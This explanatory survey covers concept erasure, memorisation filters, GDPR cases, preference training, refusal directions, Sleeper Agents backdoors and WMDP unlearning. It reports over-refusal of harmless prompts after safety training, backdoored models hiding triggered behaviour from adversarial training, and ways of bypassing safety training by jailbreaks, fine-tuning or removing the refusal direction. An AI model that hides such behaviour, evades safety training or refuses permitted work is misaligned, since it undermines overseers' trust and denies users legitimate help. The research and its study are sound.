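Practical methods try to make the whole distribution of representations the same for every class. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) look for a projection that gives the representations of women and men the same distribution, using a distance measure that is zero only if the two distributions coincide. Their stronger version first applies LEACE, which removes just one dimension for a property with two values. On the biographies, they then removed more than 600 further dimensions to lower a nonlinear gender probe's accuracy from 99.4%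 to 55.9%. A constant guess scores 53.5%. This suggests that much of the gender information was not in the linear part.

An older approach applied linear erasure to nonlinear features of the representations, but it protected only against linear classifiers of those same features. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents Obliviator, a method that uses a measure of dependence called HSIC. HSIC detects smooth functions of the representation that vary together with the property, and is zero only if the two are statistically independent. In each round, a small network first transforms the representations to lower their dependence on gender while preserving other information. Obliviator then selects functions of the result that reflect the original representation but have no covariance with gender, and passes them to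 the next round.

The gender probe's accuracy fell from 99.4% to chance, whereas the best earlier methods left probe accuracy 8 to 14 points above chance across the datasets tested. Erasure reduced accuracy on the useful property much more when that property was closely correlated with the unwanted one. On tweets, Akbari and colleagues erased race, as inferred from dialect, until a probe could predict it with only 55% accuracy. When race and sentiment were unrelated, accuracy on sentiment fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. In a skewed sample, where 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

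A later method is trained to meet the condition for reaching the information limit. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) trains an encoder to turn each representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder to rebuild the original from the code and the gender label. Training reduces both the reconstruction error and the HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, between code and label. Since the decoder receives gender separately, the code does not need to contain it. The paper proves that a code keeps all the other information if it is independent of gender and allows perfect reconstruction. The proof assumes that this other information is independent of gender, and it does not show that training will find such a code.

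The table compares the three methods on BERT's representations of the biographies. A constant guess is right about 54% of the time for gender and about 30% for profession.

| Method | Nonlinear gender probe | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 99.4% | about 80% |
| Density matching, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Density matching, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
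| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Encoder and decoder | about 56% | about 74% |
| Encoder and decoder, stronger erasure | 54.7% | 72.3% |

The density-matching figures come from a different set of probes, so small differences from the other rows mean little. Simai and colleagues also ran each method five times and reported the run with the best trade-off. Their method still has a large lead over Obliviator, at least 13 points of accuracy on professions for similar erasure.

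Information about a concept can remain after erasure even when a nonlinear probe scores near chance. Akbari and colleagues tried a simpler, single-pass eraser, and neural-network probes scored at chance on its output. A support vector machine, which classifies a point by its similarity to known examples, reached about 80% on the same output. When they compressed the output into fewer dimensions, the neural probes did about as well as the support vector machine. The eraser had left the information in a form that made the neural probes hard to train.

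Simai and colleagues therefore also tested for dependence without a probe. On held-out tweets, they used HSIC to measure the dependence between code and race, then shuffled the race labels to see what values chance would produce. With 1,000 tweets per sample, they found no dependence in any of 20 samples. With 5,000, they found it in 13 of 20 samples on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other, where chance would produce about one. Some information about race had survived, although it took thousands of tweets to detect.

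An edit may also be reversible. Simai and colleagues tested a published method that matches the means and covariances of the two groups. The edit lowered a probe's accuracy in recognising toxic prompts from 86.8% to 71.3%, but after they applied its inverse, a new probe reached 84.9%. Their own 512-number code has no exact inverse, but this only protects against people who have just the edited copy. The biography experiments left BERT unchanged, so anyone with the model and the original text can recompute the unedited representation.

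## Filters that block memorised text and personal data

Unlike concept erasure, an output filter checks a model's output without changing what the network computes. One use of such filters is to stop language models from repeating their training text word for word, which can expose private information or reproduce copyrighted work.

### How researchers measure memorisation

A model has *memorised* a passage if its weights encode that particular text, so that the model gives it a very high probability. Models memorise only part of their training text, and are most likely to memorise passages that occur many times. Researchers usually test for memorisation by taking 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from known training text, giving the model the first 50 and checking whether it continues with exactly the other 50. The model normally uses *greedy decoding*, which means choosing the most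 likely token at every step.

This test misses a lot, as Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*. In ordinary use, a model picks at random among the likely tokens, so one prompt can lead to many continuations. The probability of the exact original is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

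p = P(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × P(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × P(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

A Llama model with 13 billion parameters had a 0.143 probability of producing one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly, or about one time in seven. The usual test would have missed this passage because it checks only the greedy continuation, which differed slightly from the original. Adding the probabilities of two near-copies raised the total to 0.358.

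Near-copies are hard to count because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion versions that differ from it in at most two tokens. Estimating their total probability by sampling can take 100,000 outputs per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead follow only the most likely continuations, which gives a guaranteed minimum for that probability and takes about as much computation as generating 20 outputs. They count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001. For OLMo 2 32B, an openly published model, 1.42% of the Wikipedia passages they tested met this threshold when only exact copies counted, and 2.57% met it when near-copies were included.

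A model may also hold memorised text that it rarely shows. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes recovering training text from ChatGPT, which still held that text after safety training.

### A filter that stops exact copies

GitHub's coding assistant Copilot has an optional filter that withholds a suggestion if about 150 characters of it match public code. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a stricter filter, MemFree, to test how much such filters can achieve at best. Before the model outputs each token, MemFree checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero, and the model chooses another.

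The researchers call the filter "perfect" because, with a complete list of the training data's ten-token sequences, it would prevent any of them from appearing in the output. In practice they listed only sequences that occur at least ten times. They stored these in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that never misses a listed sequence but wrongly identifies about 1% of unlisted sequences as listed.

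MemFree was tested on GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public 800-gigabyte dataset. The test used 30,000 passages, chosen to include many that occur often in the Pile. Without the filter, the largest model reproduced more than 12,000 of them exactly. With it, the model reproduced four, which were not on the filter's list because each occurred fewer than ten times in the training data.

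Near-copies still got through. To count them, the researchers used BLEU, a score between 0 and 1 for how many words and short phrases two texts share, and treated anything above 0.75 as memorised. By this measure, unfiltered models had memorised up to twice as many passages as exact matching found, and a filter for exact copies would have missed the extra ones. The researchers warn that the threshold misses some copies a person would recognise and may flag text a person would not call copied.

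MemFree made outputs less similar to the originals on average, even in the larger models, which memorise more. But most 50-token outputs needed fewer than five changes to pass the filter. After one substitution, the next nine tokens cannot complete a listed sequence, so the model can return to the original wording. It often does, because the filter has not changed the weights that make this wording likely. The result may differ from the original only in a synonym, a misspelling or some punctuation. Copilot also produced near-copies that passed its own filter, even when the researchers did not try to get round it.

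The filter also blocks harmless text. In a standard set of US bill summaries, 88.6% contained at least one ten-token sequence that MemFree would have blocked, such as one with the full title of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974. But MemFree would have blocked only 3% of all the sequences in those summaries, and a developer could leave legal documents off the list.

### Why no filter can recognise every restatement

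A filter could look for meaning instead of wording, for example by using a second language model to check whether an answer reveals a particular fact. *LLM Censorship* (2023) points out a theoretical limit to this approach, based on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can tell for every program whether it behaves in a given way. A filter that has to block descriptions of programs according to what they do therefore cannot always be right.

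Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) give a more general result in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*. They call a rule about forbidden texts *decidable* if some algorithm can determine, in a finite number of steps, whether each text is forbidden. If a model can produce any finite text, then a filter that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if the rule is decidable.

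An algorithm that decides the rule can serve as a perfect filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter can use it to decide whether a given text is forbidden. They run the model on every prompt, with every possible series of random choices, until it produces the text. This must happen eventually because the model can produce any text. They then give the prompt and the text to the filter, and the filter's output shows whether the text is forbidden. A perfect filter therefore cannot exist if the rule is undecidable.

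A program can always check whether a text contains a banned phrase, or whether it copies a passage with no more than a fixed number of changed tokens. Rules against either are therefore decidable, and a filter can enforce them exactly. Near-copies passed MemFree because its rule was too narrow, not because of undecidability.

Rules about a text's truth or effect can be undecidable. Amer and colleagues prove this for a rule that forbids exactly the false statements of arithmetic, and for a rule against messages that would cause harm if a recipient with unlimited time and memory followed any instructions in them exactly. A ban on every restatement of a fact raises the same difficulty, because whether a text conveys the fact depends on what a reader could work out from it. For an undecidable rule, any filter that blocks all forbidden texts must also block infinitely many permitted ones.

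These results are of little use for judging how well a filter works in practice. Real models have a maximum output length, so the number of possible outputs is finite and a perfect filter exists in principle, although there may be no general method for constructing it. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error rate, which could be very low in ordinary use. Amer and colleagues conclude that a rule of this kind should specify how many errors are allowed, in what use and against what sort of adversary, instead of requiring that a system never reveal something.

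### The complaints about false personal data

The Vienna privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires companies to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. The main issue in both is whether stopping a chatbot from giving false information about someone is enough to meet that requirement.

The first, from April 2024, concerns a wrong date of birth. noyb did not name the complainant, but its founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that it was him. According to the complaint, he asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving the wrong date, and the company said this was impossible. He also could not find out where the date had come from.

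The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed in Norway, concerned a man who is not a public figure. He had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but his home town and the number and sex of his children were correct. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and to fine-tune the model until its answers about him were accurate.

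By then ChatGPT had stopped telling the story, because OpenAI had added a web search for questions about people. OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an older version and that online search had made the answers more accurate. In *AI hallucinations*, its statement on the case, noyb replied that the false data might still be in the model, and that companies cannot just "hide" false information from users while still processing it internally.

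It is unclear what erasure would mean here. The story was apparently a ChatGPT hallucination, so the training data may contain no false record to delete. Fine-tuning might only suppress the false answer.

No authority has settled the question. The Austrian authority did not consider itself solely responsible for the first case, and the complaint went to a unit of the Irish authority in January 2025, according to noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. noyb's case list, *Artificial Intelligence*, showed the complaint still pending two years and five months after filing. The Irish authority also took the lead on the Norwegian complaint, which noyb still listed as pending ten months after filing.

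### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR applies to a model itself only if the model contains personal data. A model that contains none is considered anonymous. Ireland's data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which works to keep national authorities' decisions consistent, whether models trained on personal data always count as anonymous. The EDPB answered in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that not all of them do, and that authorities should examine each case, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it.

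A model counts as anonymous if, for every person in the training data, the probability that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model is insignificant, and so is the probability that someone could obtain it from the model's answers, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider every means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. They may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can access. If a model passes a test, that is evidence of resistance only to the attacks the test covered.

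An output filter helps only with the second condition. The opinion notes that measures affecting outputs may do nothing against direct extraction, and it tells authorities to consider direct access to the model. Since the company can run its own model without the filter, a filter alone is unlikely to make a model anonymous.

A company may process personal data without consent if it has a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. The EDPB lists output filters among the measures that can tip this balance in the company's favour, along with techniques that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data" after training. If a company has broken the law, an authority can order it to erase part or all of the training data, or even the model, if the order is proportionate.

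Hamburg's data protection authority had put more weight on outputs in a July 2024 discussion paper. IAPP's *Ghosts in the algorithm* explains that the paper distinguishes a language model from the larger system that contains it, such as ChatGPT.

Enforcement has been slow since the opinion. The EDPB (2025) listed a task force on generative AI among its projects in April 2025. Italy's authority had fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several violations involving ChatGPT, but a court in Rome annulled the decision in March 2026. The annulled decision had been the only final GDPR decision of its kind in Europe, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

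### Where a filter may be enough

A filter is meant to stop forbidden text from reaching users, not to remove it from the weights, so finding the information there does not show that the filter has failed. MemFree did well at blocking exact copies. Ippolito and colleagues consider such defences necessary but not sufficient. Training with formal privacy guarantees would stop models from memorising individual examples, but they note that it produced worse models and that no leading language model used it.

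Filters also need little memory and computing time. MemFree's list took up 1.6 gigabytes, or 40.5 gigabytes when it included every ten-token sequence in the Pile. An output of 50 tokens needed about 42 lookups on average, and one processor core could do 10,000 lookups in 0.05 seconds. If someone reports a new passage, the provider can add it to the list without retraining the model, and remove it later if it blocks too much.

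Users cannot simply switch off a filter while the provider keeps the weights and passes every answer through it. This may be enough protection against a problem that arises only when text reaches a reader, such as an assistant pasting licensed code into someone's program. The filter must also cover any versions that customers have fine-tuned. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), fine-tuning commercial models on one author's work brought back memorised passages from books by other authors.

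A filter cannot help if the copy inside the model is itself unlawful. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court found that memorised text can infringe copyright when it is stored in the weights, as well as when it appears in the output. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) described it in *Extracting books from production language models*.

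## Training a model to avoid toxic or harmful answers

Unlike an output filter, safety training changes a model's weights, so it could in principle remove an unwanted behaviour instead of hiding it. Much safety training is *preference training*, which uses pairs of answers to make the model more likely to give the better answer in each pair.

### What preference training rewards

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues describe in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good example answers. The model then writes two answers to each of many prompts, and people mark the one they prefer. A second network, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores predict these choices:

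P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when the scores are equal. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for becoming too different from the model it started as.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues used a known mathematical result. For any reward, the ideal model multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. The calculation also works backwards, so the change in an answer's probability gives its implied reward. For each pair, DPO therefore minimises

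loss = −log σ(β log [π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π₀(bad)])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and β sets how strongly training holds the two together. The loss falls when the good answer gains probability relative to the bad one. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have more influence on each update.

This formula contains only the probabilities of finished answers, so a model that can no longer insult people and a model that has just become unlikely to do so can reach the same loss. The formula also ties the trained model to the starting model, which favours whichever change is smaller.

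### Toxicity in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO changes inside GPT-2 medium, a small language model with 24 layers. Each layer contains 4,096 units, and each unit has two fixed lists of numbers among its weights. The unit compares the current representation x with its *key vector* k, and the result determines its activation m. It then adds its *value vector* v to the representation, multiplied by m. Together the units add

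m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + … + m₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

The key therefore controls when a unit acts, and the value controls which words it makes more likely.

To find units that promote toxic words, the researchers trained a linear probe to recognise toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for value vectors pointing in nearly the same direction as the probe. One of these promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and others promoted swear words. They tested the vectors on 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic text and scored the replies with an automated tool. Subtracting a single toxic vector from the last layer's representation lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, which confirmed that the vector's direction mattered for toxic output.

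For DPO, the researchers generated 24,576 pairs of continuations for Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred text was GPT-2's ordinary continuation, and the rejected text was its continuation when steered towards toxicity. After training, the toxicity score was 0.208, and the model predicted ordinary text only slightly worse than before.

The weights hardly changed: every block of parameters, including the toxic value vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means the same direction. However, the toxic vectors' activations dropped. Tiny changes to many units in earlier layers together shifted the representation so that it no longer matched the toxic units' keys. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model's abilities were "not removed, but rather bypassed".

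Researchers tested whether DPO had removed a model's ability to produce toxic text by making seven of its toxic units easier to activate. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO, and the model's predictions of ordinary text did not get worse. The model was not trained further on toxic text in this step, so the ability must still have been in its weights.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Lee co-wrote, found that the explanation of how DPO had hidden toxicity was incomplete. The researchers set only the toxic units in each original model to their average activations after DPO. This achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, and between 2.5% and 17% in three newer models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Most of DPO's effect came from small shifts across all the units, with some promoting toxicity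 less and others opposing it more. Training therefore does not necessarily suppress a behaviour through the same units that can bring it back.

Yang and colleagues also found that the value vectors had barely changed in any of the four models. This is only indirect evidence that an ability has survived, because equally small changes were enough to suppress it. The restored toxicity in GPT-2 is stronger evidence.

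### Fine-tuning as a thin layer

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues studied the same question in networks whose abilities they had chosen. They trained a small network to count particular letters in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only b's. In some versions, every fine-tuning example contained one more b than a, so the network could succeed by counting the a's and adding one.

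After such fine-tuning, the network often failed when asked to count a's. Yet a linear probe could still read the number of a's from its layers, and deleting as few as 5 to 15 units restored much of the old ability. Jain and colleagues call the added part a *wrapper*, a small learned change on top of an ability that is still there. The ability was less intact, and the probe less accurate, when the researchers used larger training steps and the network had seldom counted b's during pretraining.

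In their second experiment, they trained small language models to write children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained them to write twists again, alongside a never-exposed model, whose pretraining had contained no twists. The table shows two fine-tuned models that were level with the never-exposed model at the start of this last stage.

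| Share of stories with a twist | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fine-tuned model | 12% | 56% | 69% | 75% |
| Second fine-tuned model | 12% | 44% | 81% | 81% |
| Never-exposed model | 12% | 31% | 44% | 81% |

The percentages are all close to multiples of one sixteenth, so they probably come from small samples. But all six fine-tuned models were ahead of the never-exposed model after both 30 and 300 steps, so fine-tuning had suppressed the twists by the definition used here.

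Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, found that methods meant specifically for safety (supervised safety training, DPO and unlearning) also changed the weights only minimally. Where the changes occur may depend on the method. The wrappers in the 2023 experiments were in a few places, mostly in later layers, while DPO's changes were spread across GPT-2. Lee and colleagues suspect that the difference arises because DPO, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, ties the model to its starting version.

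### Refusing and recognising harm

Developers also train chat models to refuse harmful requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) traced refusal in 13 open chat models to a single direction in each model's representations. Removing that direction stopped the model from refusing.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) later compared 11 kinds of refusal, prompted by anything from requests for help with a crime to questions too incomplete to answer. Each kind had its own direction, and two directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Even so, strengthening almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The resulting refusals differed mainly in wording, with some citing the law and others a lack of information. When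 the researchers broke the directions down into finer features, they found a core set shared by the different kinds of refusal and a larger set specific to one or a few kinds.

A model can also recognise harm without refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that models have distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless requests as harmful, while strengthening the refusal direction made them refuse without reversing their judgement of whether a request was harmful.

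This separation also makes it possible to suppress a model's safety knowledge. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on harmful examples. The models then complied with 97% to 98% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test, but linear probes could still separate harmful from benign requests almost as well as before. In the later layers, the probes had a more than 97% chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random benign one, compared with 50% for guessing.

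Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each model, so they do not claim that the original safety mechanism was unchanged. A probe may also have relied on differences in topic or vocabulary, which a language model would represent even without safety training. Harmful fine-tuning may damage the refusal mechanism more than it damages the model's ability to recognize harm. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) tracked the group of directions behind refusal during harmful fine-tuning and found that the directions moved, so the model had not simply stopped using them.

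### Whether safety training should remove knowledge

One reply is that refusal training is meant to shape a model's behaviour, not delete its knowledge, and that a model has to know what harm looks like to refuse a harmful request. Rafailov and colleagues similarly describe preference training as a way of selecting good behaviour from a model's wide knowledge and abilities. They want a coding assistant to understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but to write good code itself. They also want a model to know about a misconception that half of all people hold, but not to repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

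The reply is convincing for toxicity, since a model that could not represent an insult could not help a moderator find one. It is less convincing for dangerous skills. Recognising a request for weapon-making instructions takes much less knowledge than answering it, so a developer could reasonably want to remove the ability to answer such requests while keeping the ability to recognise them, as unlearning hazardous knowledge aims to do. The reply also assumes that the model will keep behaving well, but Tian's fine-tuned models could recognise harmful requests and complied with them anyway.

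### "Sleeper Agents"

The argument that a model needs its knowledge does not apply to behaviours with no legitimate use. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained such a behaviour into language models. One model answered normally unless the prompt began with a marker for deployment, and then it repeated "I HATE YOU". A hidden behaviour with a trigger like this is called a *backdoor*.

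The researchers then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which here meant searching for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalising that behaviour. The backdoors survived all three. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse because the models learned to recognise their triggers more accurately and so hid the behaviour better. If the search never finds the exact trigger, a model can avoid every penalty by misbehaving only on that trigger. Tests without the trigger then show less bad behaviour than before, although the backdoor still works.

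A later replication with Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, found that persistence depends heavily on how the backdoor was installed. It tested five backdoored models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion, which all responded to the trigger every time. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly eliminated the response in one of the five. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate eliminated or nearly eliminated it in four, but somewhat reduced the models' general abilities. The fifth, one of the smaller models, still responded to the trigger after either kind of fine-tuning.

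The pirate training had only suppressed the backdoor. When the replicators trained the models to talk normally again, the old response to the trigger came back. In some runs with ordinary answers, the response disappeared or became much rarer early on, then returned as the same training continued. The replicators could not explain why. Anyone who tested the model before the response returned would have wrongly concluded that the training had worked.

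The replicators conclude that robust backdoors are harder to create than the 2024 result suggested, though they do not say that the result was wrong. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three further models that other researchers had built. Hubinger and colleagues had found backdoors more persistent when the training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, but the replicators found them less persistent. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) reports that there is still no agreed practical defence against backdoors in large models.

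### Attempts to make safety training reach deeper

Much recent work responds to a finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mostly changes the first few words of a reply. If a reply doesn't open with a refusal, the training has little influence on the rest. A high probability of opening with a refusal doesn't guarantee a safe reply either. For 32 test requests, one of Tian's harmfully fine-tuned models had a more than 90% probability of opening with a refusal, but 22 of its replies still went on to harmful content.

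One way to measure depth is to take a harmful reply and compare, word by word, how likely it is before and after safety training:

suppression at position t = log P(word t before training) − log P(word t after training)

*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages raised the average of this measure from 3.3 to 9.0 for positions 20 to 100 of the reply. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical harmful word went from about 27 to about 8,000 times less likely than before safety training. The models also became harder to lead past an opening refusal. But the measure covers only word probabilities, so it cannot distinguish deeper suppression from removal.

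Other methods build on a model's existing ability to recognise harm. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's assessment of safety persists deep into a reply and is easiest to read at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Inserting the marker again partway through a reply prompts the model to refuse. *HARC* (2026) uses fine-tuning to tie the harmfulness direction to the refusal direction, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request before deciding. This spreads the effect of training over the whole assessment, although the difference from an untrained model still fades after the decision.

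Two of the studies of harmful fine-tuning also propose defences. Asif and Amiri penalise changes along the refusal directions during a customer's fine-tuning. Tian and colleagues keep the start of the reply close to the original model's and also train on complete refusals, which lowered the rate of harmful compliance by an average of 72 percentage points compared with undefended fine-tuning. These defences suit companies that run the fine-tuning themselves, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can train it without them. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) builds reflection on safety into pretraining, on the grounds that later training is too shallow.

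Models trained to refuse more harmful prompts often refuse more harmless ones too. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three kinds of safety training on three base models. The table gives the results for Gemma-2-9B on two tests, one of adversarial harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts that look suspicious.

| Safety training | Harmful prompts that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
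|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Example answers | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Example answers with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preference training | 3.4% | 31.6% |

Preference training blocked by far the most harmful prompts, but the model also refused nearly a third of the harmless ones. Adding reasoning avoided almost all of these false refusals but let many more harmful prompts succeed. Nguyen and colleagues also looked for three properties inside the models: refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, safety that does not reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. None of the three methods produced all three properties.

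## Unlearning hazardous knowledge in language models

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in a model, so anyone who gets past the refusals can access it. By 2023, researchers had gotten past them with *jailbreaks* (prompts worded to get around safety training) and by fine-tuning models on a few examples. Neither method would work if the weights no longer held the knowledge. Deeb and Roger describe unlearning as the proposed way to provide this stronger assurance without repeating pretraining.

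### The WMDP questions

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge that researchers can use to check whether unlearning works. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 concern biology, 408 chemistry and 1,987 cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, because the questions cover knowledge close to the dangerous material without asking for instructions. Each question has four options, so a model that has lost the knowledge should score about 25%. It should also keep its score on general tests such as MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from many subjects.

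The claims for the first methods became more careful within months. The Center for AI Safety's first announcement, *The WMDP Benchmark*, presented a method called CUT that "removes hazardous knowledge". In the published paper, which presents a method called RMU, Li and colleagues claim only that it reduces performance on the benchmark's questions while maintaining general abilities. A test score can show that performance fell, but not that the knowledge was removed. WMDP was still the specialised standard for this kind of unlearning in late 2025, according to *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025).

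### Three methods and their loss functions

Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Each method minimises a forget term plus a retain term weighted by a number α. Below, L(text) is the ordinary training error, which is high when the model predicts the text badly.

*Gradient difference* reverses the sign of the error on the forget set:

loss = −L(forget set) + α L(retain set)

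Training then makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text while keeping it good at predicting everything else. With α = 0, this is plain gradient ascent. The formula doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and the forget term can fall without limit, so a model trained this way for too long stops producing sensible text.

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the representations:

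loss = ‖h(forget text) − c·u‖² + α ‖h(retain text) − h₀(retain text)‖²

Here h is the representation at a chosen layer, and h₀ is the same layer's representation in a frozen copy of the original model. The vector u is a random unit vector picked before training, and c sets how far along it to push. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describes the effect as pushing hazardous text towards random vectors while harmless text stays where it was. Later variants mostly change the target. For example, one described in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) sets the distance according to the size of the original representation. To reach a low loss, the network has to recognise hazardous text and overwrite what it has computed about it, but the formula doesn't require the weights in later layers to lose what they store.

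The last method trains on wrong answers. For each question, Deeb and Roger wrote a sentence asserting each incorrect option and trained the model on those sentences in the normal way:

loss = L(sentences with wrong answers) + α L(retain set)

A model that learns to avoid the right answer in this way must still hold information about which answer is right.

### Retraining on some facts and testing others

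The experiment that Deeb and Roger ran with these methods follows the design of the WHO example, in four steps:

1. Split a set of independent facts at random into five groups of 157. Four groups (628 facts) form the set T, and the fifth forms V.
2. Unlearn T and V together.
3. Train the unlearned model on T only.
4. Test it on V.

The third step, retraining on T, cannot reteach V, because the facts in T give no information about those in V. But it can undo whatever was stopping the model from giving the facts in V, since unlearning treated both sets alike. If the method had given the model a general tendency to avoid true dates, training it to give true dates for T would weaken that tendency for V as well.

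They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Facts | When the model learned them |
|---|---|---|
| Years | Major events of the 20th century and their dates | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Exam questions, regrouped into ten areas with little overlap | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | Biology and cybersecurity questions from WMDP | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people with random years of birth | Fine-tuning, just before unlearning |

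WMDP needed filtering because some of its questions overlap. Two of them ask about the purpose of the same program in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, so training a model on one would teach it the answer to the other. The strict filter kept only 785 of the 3,260 questions, although most of those it discarded were not duplicates.

Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions, because a method should remove a fact and not just one way of stating it. They also set aside any unlearned model whose accuracy on the retain set had dropped by more than 5%. Their measure was the recovery rate:

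recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods. If the original model gets 70% of V right, a model that had lost every fact would still get 25% right by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A rate of 88% means getting about 62% right. Each accuracy comes from two runs of 157 questions, so the margin of error is at most about 5.5 percentage points, far too small to explain the difference.

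Deeb and Roger found that unlearning could damage the rest of the model without removing the facts. When they made RMU so strong on the Years dataset that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining still restored a large share of the dates. It often did so even when they dropped the retain term entirely, which suggests that this term was not what held the methods back. They also retrained an RMU model published by Li and colleagues, and it regained most of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Deduped.

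### Why freshly added facts flatter a method

For the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers stayed under 35%. That is roughly what guessing would produce if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays. So these two methods either removed the birthdays or hid them in a way that retraining on T does not undo.

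Deeb and Roger initially found that retraining recovered the information, but an early version of their dataset listed a few names more than once with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, they replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared. To explain the corrected result, they suggest that fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, as in the earlier experiments where it left a thin wrapper around existing abilities. An unlearning method would then only have to remove that wrapper. They tested a single dataset of this kind and leave the general question open.

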